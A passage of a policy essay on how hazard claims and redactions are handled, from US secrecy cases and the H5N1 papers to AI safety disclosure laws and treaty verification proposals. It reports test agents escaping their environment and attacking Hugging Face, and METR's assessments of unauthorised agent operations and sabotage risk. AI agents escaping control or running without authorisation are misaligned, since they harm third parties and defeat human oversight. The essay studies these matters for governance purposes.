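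Between 1996 and the mid-2010s, the panel released more text from roughly seven in ten of the documents it ruled on, some in full and others in part, according to annual reports from the office that oversees classification. The panel's decisions were made by security officials who had good reason to take secrecy seriously, and they concerned text that the agencies had twice refused to release.

The 70% figure can't be taken as the share of American secrets that are unjustified, because people appeal the refusals that look weakest or matter most to them. Suppose agencies withhold 1,000 documents and are wrong about 100. Experienced requesters might appeal 70 of those 100 and only 30 of the other 900. A panel that made no mistakes would then overrule the agencies in 70% of appeals, although they had been wrong in only 10% of cases. The figure is also biased downward, because agencies have already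 released the easy material by the time a case reaches the panel.

A reversal also doesn't mean that the original claim was false. Many of the documents are decades old, and information that was dangerous to release in 1965 may be harmless now. The panel doesn't ask about motive, so the figures don't separate excessive caution from deliberate cover-ups. They do show that an agency's review of its own decision is a poor substitute for outside review. However, appeals to the panel often wait for years.

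#### United States v. Reynolds

In the best-known American ruling on secrecy, the judges sided with the government without reading the disputed document. In October 1948, a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people on board. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying that disclosure would harm national security.

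The trial judge ordered the government to show the report to him alone. When it refused, he drew an adverse inference, treating the government's negligence as established, and awarded the widows damages. The Supreme Court overturned this six to three in 1953. It held that a court must decide whether a claim of secrecy is justified, but should not insist on seeing the document, even in private, if the circumstances show a reasonable danger that it contains military secrets. The more the other side needs the evidence, the more closely a judge should examine the claim. The court said the widows had an alternative because the government had offered to let them question the surviving crew. The widows later settled for less than the trial judge had awarded.

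The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and the daughter of one of the engineers found a copy through the internet in 2000. It described an engine fire and a failure to fit heat shields that the Air Force had ordered for the aircraft, but gave no details of the secret equipment. The families saw this as proof that the government had used national security to hide its negligence.

They went back to court, alleging fraud, and lost. A federal appeals court ruled in 2005 that the Air Force's claim could be read as covering the workings of the B-29 and the nature of its mission as well as the equipment on board, and that the report did reveal something about the plane's workings and mission. That reading is possible, since the B-29 was still in service and officials in the early Cold War were nervous about small details, but it is generous. The government could have blacked out a few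 lines and released the rest, and the part it most wanted to avoid discussing in court was about the heat shields.

A judge who read the report in 1950 could have compared it with the Air Force's claim in an afternoon. The families waited half a century, and by then a court was reconstructing what officials might reasonably have feared. The Supreme Court worried that even a private reading creates some risk of a leak. That risk was real but small, and the Blaškić judges, who shared the worry, dealt with it by allowing only one reader.

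### Two bird flu papers

In 2011, experts had to judge an information hazard in the strict sense, and nobody accused the people involved of hiding anything. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had separately made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

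The American government, which had paid for the research, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. The board, made up mostly of outside scientists, reviews papers that the government sends it and can only give advice. Its members read the full manuscripts and weighed the benefits of publication against the risk that someone would use the methods to cause a pandemic. In December 2011 they unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The journals delayed publication, and *Science* said it would support the cuts only if the government found a way to get the details to researchers who needed them.

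In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss two unpublished papers on H5N1 flu. The group included both lead researchers, other flu specialists and representatives of the journals. Laboratories in countries with H5N1 outbreaks wanted to know the mutations described in the papers so that they could watch for them in birds. But nobody had a workable system for deciding who would receive the full text, or for stopping those people from passing it on. The meeting concluded that the journals should eventually publish both papers in full, after a delay to explain the work to the public and review laboratory safety.

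The American board reviewed the revised manuscripts again at the end of March. The alarm had come partly from the impression that the ferrets infected through the air had died, and Fouchier's new version made it clearer that they had not. Members also heard new evidence about the value of the mutations for surveillance, received a classified briefing, and learned that American law would make it difficult to share the details only with selected foreigners. They voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's.

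The board changed its mind partly in response to evidence, and it deserves credit for reversing itself within about three months. The danger had not gone away, though, as the six dissenting votes show. One of the six, Michael Osterholm, complained to the government that the agenda and speakers had been chosen to produce the result. The Geneva meeting had a similar problem, because flu researchers, who are best able to understand such a paper, also have the most to lose from restrictions on publishing. An inspectorate assessing a hazard claim about a rare technique would have to choose its experts from an equally small field.

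The board's first answer was a reasonable compromise in principle, but it failed because no trusted group of readers was ready to receive the material withheld from the public. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government, which had decided that the manuscript was subject to export controls, gave him a licence to send it abroad.

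## How are hazard-based redactions handled in AI today?

AI developers have mostly decided for themselves what is too dangerous to publish, whereas the two bird flu papers went to a panel of outside scientists before publication. Rules in California, New York and the European Union now call for published safety documents, and each sets terms for what a developer may leave out. One developer has let an outside evaluator read its full reports and comment publicly on the redactions.

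### California's rule

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must publish a short report with each new model. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. These larger developers must summarise their assessments of those risks in each model's report.

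California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets a developer make redactions "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version and keep the unredacted information for five years.

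The duty to describe a redaction should let readers tell whether it protects a trade secret or public safety, which readers of classified American documents often cannot do. But the duty applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This exception makes sense for an idea hazard, where even a description could give the idea away. It also lets a developer explain less by claiming a greater danger.

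SB 53 does not leave it to the developer to judge whether a redaction is "necessary", so a court could find that a redaction was unjustified. The World Trade Organization's security exception, by contrast, covers action that a state "considers necessary". California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation when a large developer publishes a document that does not comply with SB 53.

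Nobody outside the developer would normally know whether a redaction was justified. SB 53 does not name any official entitled to see the full text, so the attorney general would need some other reason to investigate. The developer keeps the only copy, and the law's penalties do not clearly cover destroying it.

SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report their employer to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law. A safety researcher who knew that a "public safety" redaction hid an embarrassing test result could report it under this protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

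A developer can also withhold information without redacting anything. It only has to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and it does not have to mark what a summary leaves out, so readers cannot see an omission the way they can see a redaction. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

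Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. The public does not receive these summaries. The right to redact covers only published documents, so it does not apply to them. But developers write the summaries themselves, and the law does not give the office the assessments behind them.

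### Who sees the full text elsewhere?

The version of New York's RAISE Act that became law in December 2025 required large developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In March 2026 the state replaced that version with one modelled on California's SB 53. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats SB 53's redaction rule almost word for word and, like SB 53, does not specify who may see the redacted material.

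The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and could still become stricter than California's, because it creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements. For example, the office could require developers to send it their safety frameworks. It could try to use this power to ask for unredacted copies, though the law does not mention them.

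The European Union's regulator gets much more information. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, their unredacted safety framework and a detailed safety report on each model. They may redact the report only where a national security law that applies to them requires it.

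The public may get less information under the European code than in California. Under the code, developers publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safety or security measures, and the code does not expressly require them to justify each removal.

The European arrangement is better suited to hazard claims because a few officials with a duty of confidentiality can see dangerous details that are withheld from the public. They can also compare the public summary with the full report, which officials in California and New York cannot automatically do. Its main weakness is the exception for national security laws. Most of the leading developers are American, so a US secrecy order could limit what EU officials see, and they would have no obvious way to challenge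 it.

### Security work outside the rules

Much military and intelligence work needs no redaction because the rules do not apply to it. The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that a government or company supplies or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a system that an army shares with a civilian agency is still covered in its civilian use. But the Act does not require anyone to report that a system is exempt, so outsiders may not know there is an exemption to dispute.

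The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities related to protecting their national security interests, provided those activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The text does not specify who decides whether an activity qualifies, so in practice the government concerned will usually decide first.

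SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so such a contract could stop a developer from publishing information that the law would otherwise require. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out the lawful activity of the federal government.

The European AI Act has a more careful rule for some sensitive systems. When police or immigration authorities develop certain high-risk systems themselves, they keep the technical documents on their own premises. The regulator can see the documents immediately on request, but only through staff with the right security clearance. This resembles the nuclear safeguards rule that lets inspectors study a sensitive plant's design without taking the documents away. It shows that lawmakers can keep security information unpublished and still subject it to review.

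### The first disputes

In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The dispute concerned the company's own safety commitments rather than a redaction.

Secrecy became an issue after an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing experimental models as agents (software that carries out tasks with little human direction). Some of the agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the court filing described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

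According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the attack. The statute's definitions probably explain why. Loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The other categories of reportable incident require physical injury from stolen model weights, harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

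When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, it therefore relied on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and says it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications".

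These are one side's allegations in a case that no court has decided, and that passage of the complaint does not include OpenAI's reasons for the redactions. OpenAI could have an honest hazard claim, since a description of an attack may reveal a software flaw that the owner has not yet fixed. Security researchers commonly hold back such details for around 90 days. But this is a much better reason for keeping details from the public than from a state investigator. It is an even weaker reason for withholding messages that OpenAI had already sent to outsiders, unless the recipients needed the details to repair their own systems.

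SB 53's right to redact would not help OpenAI here, because it does not cover answers to a subpoena. Some of the missing information was also safe to share, since knowing the number of incidents, 80, does not help anyone cause one. OpenAI could probably have published the total, the dates and the kinds of system affected without revealing a method of attack.

### GPT-4 and the blending of two reasons

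Hazard claims can easily blend into commercial ones. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, ran to nearly 100 pages but omitted the model's size, its design, the hardware and computation used, and how the company had built the training data. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models, without saying which reason applied to which omission.

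Ben Schmidt, of the AI company Nomic, complained that the report disclosed nothing about the contents of the training data, which outsiders wanted so they could judge where the model might go wrong. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding details, though he expected that to change.

OpenAI gave the commercial reason as well as the safety one, so the safety claim was not strictly a pretext. The danger may also have been real, since details of how to train a powerful model could help a careless or malicious developer. But if competition was the main reason, the company would probably have withheld much of the same material even if it had been harmless. Because the report listed the two reasons together, readers could not tell whether this was the case.

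OpenAI also said it planned to give more details to third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. This was a sensible idea, but OpenAI chose whom to ask and did not commit to publishing their advice.

SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to justify withholding its model's size, design or training data, because the report that the law requires with each model does not have to include them. The report has to cover matters such as the release date, the intended uses and any risk assessments. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to document a model's design, number of parameters and training computation, and to give this documentation to the AI Office on request.

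### An outside reader for Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic has gone further than SB 53 requires by giving its full text to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The documents were reports on sabotage risk, which is the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR explains that Anthropic gave it the report both with and without redactions and asked it to comment publicly on the cuts. It used four criteria:

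- **Scope:** what kind of material the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons that the company gave publicly.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

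None of these directly tests whether the stated reason is the real one. Materiality comes closest, because a company using a pretext would usually be hiding something that would change a reader's conclusion. A redaction that passes on justification but is highly material deserves a closer look, although the stated reason may still be the real one.

In an example from the 2025 review, Anthropic had removed details of how it trained its models and how they differed from one another, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of misuse. METR agreed with these reasons and thought the redactions were reasonable on balance. But some of the missing details mattered to its assessment, because they helped show that a newer model was not dramatically more capable than an older one.

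METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this evidence. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of how much more "effective compute" (a measure that combines computation with improvements in method) it had used to train the newer model, and that METR had received some details about how that model differed from its successor. The estimate and the details stayed secret. Readers could see what kind of evidence was missing and that an outsider had examined it, but they still had to trust METR's reading of it.

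METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. This check is modest but useful, because someone who sees only the public version cannot rule out an unmarked cut. The ten elected members of the Security Council had no outside reviewer of their own to check Iraq's declaration for unmarked cuts.

#### Five redactions in March 2026

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR published separate reviews of two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026. In the second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR counted five redacted passages. Anthropic said it had cut four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety.

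METR accepted all five redactions in substance because it thought disclosure would have downsides for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. Its minor complaints included that one of the four "intellectual property" passages contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought "public safety and operational security" would be a better label for the fifth redaction, and that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of the passages with little downside.

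The label on a redaction matters more than these mild criticisms might suggest. "Public safety" implies that everyone would be worse off if the passage got out, whereas "operational security" suggests that at least part of the harm would be to the company's own defences. The second reason may be a good one, but a reader could reasonably give it less weight. Only someone with the full text could have told which reason applied.

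Four of the five redactions were made for commercial reasons, so hazard claims accounted for few of them even in this report on catastrophic risk. That count may understate how much of the redacted material was hazardous, because a training method can be both a trade secret and a hazard, and the company that owns it has little reason to call it a hazard if calling it a trade secret is enough to withhold it.

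These reviews are encouraging, but they cover a small sample from a company that volunteered. Anthropic also knew that METR would read the full text, which gave it a reason to redact carefully. If the prospect of review improves redactions, that is an argument for review, but it also means we can infer little from these results about companies that nobody checks.

#### What the redaction review left out

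METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic answered partly with information it had not published, and some of that information changed METR's mind.

METR dropped one objection after Anthropic privately explained why the model refused AI safety research tasks less often than earlier models did. It downgraded another, about whether some training tasks rewarded models for seeking power, after Anthropic told it more about how the company had checked those tasks. By contrast, METR said that the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions.

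METR tried to indicate where private information had affected its views, and it published some of what it learned. But it did not review whether Anthropic should have included each of these facts in the report. A check on redactions can therefore succeed even when the document omits more important information. California's requirement to justify redactions has much the same gap.

METR has publicly criticised Anthropic on other matters. Its review of whether Anthropic's models could automate research (METR, 2026) found that the company's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. The review is evidence that METR does not simply approve whatever it receives, though criticising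 a company's argument is easier than forcing it to publish information it wants to withhold.

### Four companies and a silent exit

METR then tried a similar exercise across the industry. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored the models. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could release, and METR then wrote the public report.

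The companies had a week to comment on a draft of the report but could not veto it as a whole. METR called the lack of a veto an improvement on earlier arrangements that required it to submit some of its evaluations for approval. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but could not make them very hard to shut down.

METR also acknowledged limits to the exercise. A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information. Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR explicitly mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It said companies had removed a number of interesting supporting details that did not meet this standard.

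Letting companies leave silently prevents readers from drawing even a cautious inference from a refusal. Suppose six companies had joined and two had left after reading worrying private reports. The public would see four participants and no withdrawals. If the departures had been public, readers could have asked why the two left, and an innocent company would have had a reason to stay or explain itself. There is no public evidence that any company left METR's pilot, but under this design there might be none even if one had.

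METR's rule on redactions is easier to defend, because readers might learn to ignore the marks if a report marked every trivial deletion. METR instead assured readers that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This resembles an accountant's opinion, which a reader can use without seeing every receipt. But it depends on METR's judgement of what is important, and other experts might have drawn a different conclusion from the deleted details.

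That judgement was not fully independent of the companies. METR said it relies on good working relationships with them, and that this affected both the silent exit and its "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stood by its conclusions, and its openness about these compromises makes those conclusions more credible. But a reader cannot tell which redactions METR would have contested if it had not needed the companies' future cooperation. METR said future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

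### What would work between states?

States could adopt some of this practice with little change. A reviewer who has both the redacted and unredacted versions of a document can confirm that its author has marked every cut, correct a misleading label and suggest a safe summary. METR did all three without publishing the redacted material. An inspectorate could also state publicly whether the missing material affected its conclusions and how much influence the inspected state had over the wording.

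Voluntary review would work badly under a treaty. Anthropic invited METR to read its reports, and the companies in the later pilot could leave without consequences. A state hiding a violation would be unlikely to invite a reviewer, and would probably leave quietly if it could. Governments can also investigate the companies, as California's lawsuit shows, but no prosecutor can subpoena a state and expect a court to enforce the subpoena in the same way.

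METR's good working relationships would also be harder to reproduce. A company can be fairly confident that METR is not a competitor, but a state may suspect that an inspector works for a rival's intelligence service. A treaty could give an inspectorate a legal right of access, so it would not have to earn each invitation. But the inspectorate would still need some cooperation in practice, and might be tempted to overlook a questionable redaction to keep the inspected state from shutting it out.

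The content of the redactions would change too. METR was assessing risk, so it could often accept the removal of a training method as a trade secret if the method made little difference to its conclusion. An inspectorate enforcing limits on AI research might need to know whether that same method was illegal, and the redacted passage might be the main evidence.

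## How could an AI agreement keep hazard claims narrow?

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, would give inspectors far more access to AI work than California, New York or the European Union gives anyone today. But it has no clause covering cases where a party declares research too dangerous to show inspectors.

### Access under the draft

The strictest rules cover training runs. Before starting a run above 10²² operations, a party must report it to the Coalition Technical Body, the inspectorate that the agreement would create. The report must include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total computation. The inspectorate's staff read the code and data under supervision, either at the training site or through a secure system that records who looked at what. They may not take data or storage devices away. Inspectors from both the United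 States and China must then approve the run in writing, after checking that the code uses only methods on an approved list.

If a party doesn't give the staff enough access, the inspectorate can refuse permission for the run. This is a good rule because the party that wants secrecy bears the consequences. Inspectors only have to show that they haven't seen enough, not that the hidden code is illegal. The draft treats chips the same way. If the inspectorate can't tell what a cluster is doing, the owner must switch it off, and inspectors check that it stays off.

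The limits on training have an exception for safety evaluations. The inspectorate's director-general decides which activities qualify, and the United States or China can veto the decision. Runs that qualify can receive a presumption of approval between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and can go above 10²⁴ under the inspectorate's oversight. A laboratory therefore stands to gain a good deal of computing power by calling its work a safety evaluation.

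A separate article covers research and does not mention safety work. It restricts only research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, and it divides that research into two classes, prohibited and controlled. Controlled research can continue, but each party has to monitor it and make all of it available to the inspectorate's Research Controls division, which can also change which research falls into each class. A study of how to hide training runs, done to catch people who hide them, would probably count as controlled.

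To check these rules, the United States and China would interview researchers and place auditors inside selected high-risk organisations, including projects that are hard to tell apart from restricted research. Many safety laboratories would fit that description. Reports of the findings would go to the agreement's Executive Council, whose only initial members would be those two countries, and would keep "as much sensitive information confidential as possible".

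### The missing clause

A laboratory in a third country that is studying how models conceal their abilities might find by accident that one of its tools makes training five times cheaper. Under the draft, each party must set up a secure system for reporting and containing such accidental discoveries, and must share the reports with the Research Controls division.

Every party has a representative in that division, and the draft doesn't specify which of them may read a report. The inspectorate must also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A government that followed the rules would give a method that multiplies the value of AI chips to the two countries best placed to use it. The government might therefore sincerely decide that the method was too dangerous to disclose.

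That government would technically be in breach, because the draft requires controlled research to be available for review and makes no exception for danger. But it would face no deadline for producing the notebooks and no duty to describe them, preserve them or prove its compliance in some other way. The power to refuse training runs wouldn't help much either. Runs below 10²² operations need no report, and they are large enough to try out many new methods. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can do that many operations in about a week.

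If another party complained, the accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council could then hold closed technical sessions or order a challenge inspection. But the Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state no such veto. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows parties to sabotage or bomb AI facilities. These procedures don't settle how the Council should judge a refusal.

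The omission is understandable because Scher and colleagues offer their text as an illustration and leave many details to annexes that negotiators would write later. Hazard claims would be a good subject for such an annex.

### What three other proposals offer

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification, each of which could catch violations if the others failed. The three technical layers are security features built into AI chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The technical layers are meant to confirm which models, data and code a party used without exposing them, so they would remove many honest reasons for secrecy.

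The six layers would do less about the accidental discovery. They are designed for work that uses thousands of chips for months, and the technical ones could fail to detect a small experiment. The technical layers can probably also be evaded until researchers solve a long list of engineering problems. Interviews and whistleblowers could reveal a small project today if someone on it is willing to talk or lies unconvincingly.

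The same report briefly suggests that an agreement could either presume that a party that won't cooperate is hiding a violation or make non-cooperation a violation in itself. The second option is better for hazard claims because it doesn't require guessing why a party refused. Innocent parties often have reasons to refuse, so a presumption of guilt would often be wrong.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) starts from the fear that inspectors will learn too much. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, proposes that monitoring systems should have "filterability", meaning that the evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else at the site and that the inspected party can check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Designers would have to test what an adversary could learn by asking many harmless questions or by combining the answers with other data.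 For example, a series of reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments.

Daley warns of a feedback loop in which a state that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave more doubt about its compliance, and its rivals demand more access. Better AI could make this worse, because a state has to consider what a rival's future systems might extract from data it hands over now. He thinks filterability could slow the loop, but says it is a conjecture that filterability could be achieved for frontier computing against a hostile state.

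Even if such a filter worked, it would suit limits on computation much better than limits on research. Inspectors can learn that a run used 10²³ operations without learning what method it used. But when the method itself is the violation, no filter can separate the evidence from the secret, so someone has to examine the method.

Britain's plan is much less developed. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes to agree during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), developers would be open about known risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check how they manage those risks. The announcement does not cover what a developer could withhold, or from whom. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards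 before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, so there is still time to add a rule on withholding. Without one, each developer could make its own exceptions to openness.

### Six rules for hazard claims

An annex on hazard claims could consist of six rules. Nearly all have some precedent, but no agreement combines them, so how they would work together is partly guesswork. The deadlines and quantities below are illustrations.

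#### 1. A hazard can change how inspectors see the material, but not whether they see it

A party would have to let inspectors read the notebooks, but it could limit access to two named inspectors, working on its own premises and on a computer with no network connection. It could also forbid copies and check the inspectors' report for dangerous details before the report left the building.

The draft already handles training code in a similar way, and nuclear inspectors can study the design of a sensitive plant without taking the documents away. The new rule would extend this approach to research records. It would also have to override the clause that sends everything to the United States and China, since otherwise a notebook shown to two inspectors would also go to both governments.

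Inspectors with the right to read all withheld material wouldn't have to read all of it. Each reading carries some risk, so they would read a sample, plus anything they had a specific reason to suspect.

The rule works better for long code than for short ideas, because an inspector can't memorise 10,000 lines but can easily remember a one-sentence idea. A dishonest party could also abuse its right to check the report by removing evidence of a violation. Inspectors should therefore always be free to report one of three conclusions (compliant, not compliant or unable to tell), none of which would help anyone train a model.

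#### 2. The party logs every claim, with its scope, reason and expiry date

Each log entry would identify the pages withheld and the people they are withheld from. It would also state whether the party is withholding them to protect the world from a danger or to protect a military or trade secret. The claim would lapse after a year unless the party renewed it. The party would have to make the entry soon after the discovery, perhaps within ten days, so that it could not invent a hazard after inspectors began asking questions.

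California's SB 53 already requires developers to describe and justify redactions in their published safety documents, and American officials who classify a document normally have to set a date or event for its release. Expiry dates are especially useful in AI, where other researchers may publish the same method within months. A party would then struggle to justify renewing a claim over information that had become public.

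Inspectors could also use the log to find out how often compliant laboratories withhold information, which they badly need to know. If similar laboratories make about four claims a year and one makes 40, that one deserves a visit, although it may simply do more dangerous work.

The main drawback is that a log of secrets shows which laboratories are making discoveries and how quickly, and a careless description of an idea hazard could give the idea away. Only the inspectorate should see full entries, while other parties get totals by country and type of reason. Officials may also start writing the same vague sentence for every claim and renewing every claim automatically, which would make the log much less useful.

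#### 3. The full text goes into a sealed deposit

On the day a party makes a hazard claim, it would lock an unaltered copy of the material in a safe on its own territory, sealed by both the party and the inspectorate. It would also give the inspectorate a cryptographic fingerprint of the text, which would expose any later change without revealing the content.

Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, worked out a system of this kind for North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of the country's nuclear and missile sites at the start of talks, and North Korea had reason to fear that the list would become a list of targets. Their solution lets a state commit to the whole list at once and reveal it piece by piece:

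1. **Divide up the map.** A grid with lines one minute of latitude and longitude apart, or roughly a mile, gives 151,200 points covering North Korea.
2. **Write an entry for every point.** The entry describes the site there or records that there is none. Only 100 to 200 points would have sites, but the empty ones get entries too, so outsiders can't count the sites.
3. **Seal each entry.** The state adds a secret random number of its own and another number supplied by the inspectors. It then puts the text through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to the text, or find a second text that matches it. The state's secret number stops outsiders from guessing an entry and testing the guess. The inspectors' number shows that the state sealed the entry after receiving it.
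4. **Combine the fingerprints.** The state joins them in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until a single fingerprint remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The state publishes the final fingerprint, which is short enough to write on a slip of paper.
5. **Open one entry at a time.** Before an inspection, the state reveals the entry for one site and the 18 neighbouring fingerprints that link it to the published one. Inspectors redo the calculation to confirm that the entry belonged to the original declaration, and learn nothing about any other point. Then they visit the site to see whether the entry is true. An entry can also contain a second sealed layer, such as the number of warheads, for the state to open later.
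6. **Challenge omissions.** If the United States suspects a site that North Korea has not revealed, it names the coordinates. North Korea must prove whether its declaration included the site. If so, the site can wait for a later inspection. If not, inspectors go there to make sure that nothing forbidden is happening.

For AI research, files or experiments would replace the points on the map. A laboratory could open one experiment to an inspector and keep the rest sealed. If a whistleblower came forward three years later, the inspectorate could check whether anyone had rewritten the record.

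*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) adapts the idea to records that change. Each time a warhead moves, its owner adds a new sealed entry linked to the previous one, along with a mathematical proof that the move obeyed the treaty. The proof doesn't reveal what the move was. The system combines American and Russian hash functions so neither side has to rely on the other's. Its developers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. A laboratory could seal its code history daily in the same way.

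A fingerprint can prove that a text is unchanged, but not that it was true to begin with. Perry and Zhukov argue that governments keep their warhead databases accurate because they need them, and that keeping a second, false set would be risky. Laboratories depend on their code history too, but AI tools could make convincing false notebooks much easier to produce.

Omissions are a bigger problem. A map has a fixed number of points, so inspectors can ask about any of them, but nobody can list every experiment a laboratory might have run, and inspectors can't ask about one they have never heard of. Records of chip use would partly solve this, because inspectors could ask about any period of time on a cluster. For example, they could ask what a given set of chips was running on the night of 3 March and require the laboratory to open the matching entry. That still wouldn't uncover work done on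 undeclared chips or on paper.

#### 4. The party offers another proof of compliance by a deadline

Other governments can't read the withheld notebooks, so the party owes them another reason to believe the work is legal. The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes a similar duty on a host that gives inspectors less than full access, but requires only "every reasonable effort". An AI agreement could keep the draft's five days for an explanation and allow 30 days for the proof.

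*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes several ways to check compliance that would reveal little sensitive information. Inspectors could re-run part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, to confirm that the laboratory's chips did what its records show. They could add up the hours the chips spent on confirmed work and show that too few hours remain for a forbidden training run. Or they could test a model inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's data.

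A laboratory might withhold transcripts in which a model helped design a pathogen, saying they came from a safety evaluation. If its chip records show that it only ran an existing model and never trained one, that claim becomes much more believable, and nobody outside has to read the transcripts. The records would help less with safety research that involves training models, because they would look much like records of forbidden work.

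Most of these methods still need years of development, and the report that proposes them calls a mutually trusted computing facility a "tall order". Interviews are available now but prove less. A party could also choose a test it knows it can pass, so the inspectorate should choose from a list the parties agreed in advance. That list should exclude any test a cheat could easily pass.

#### 5. The inspectorate audits claims at random

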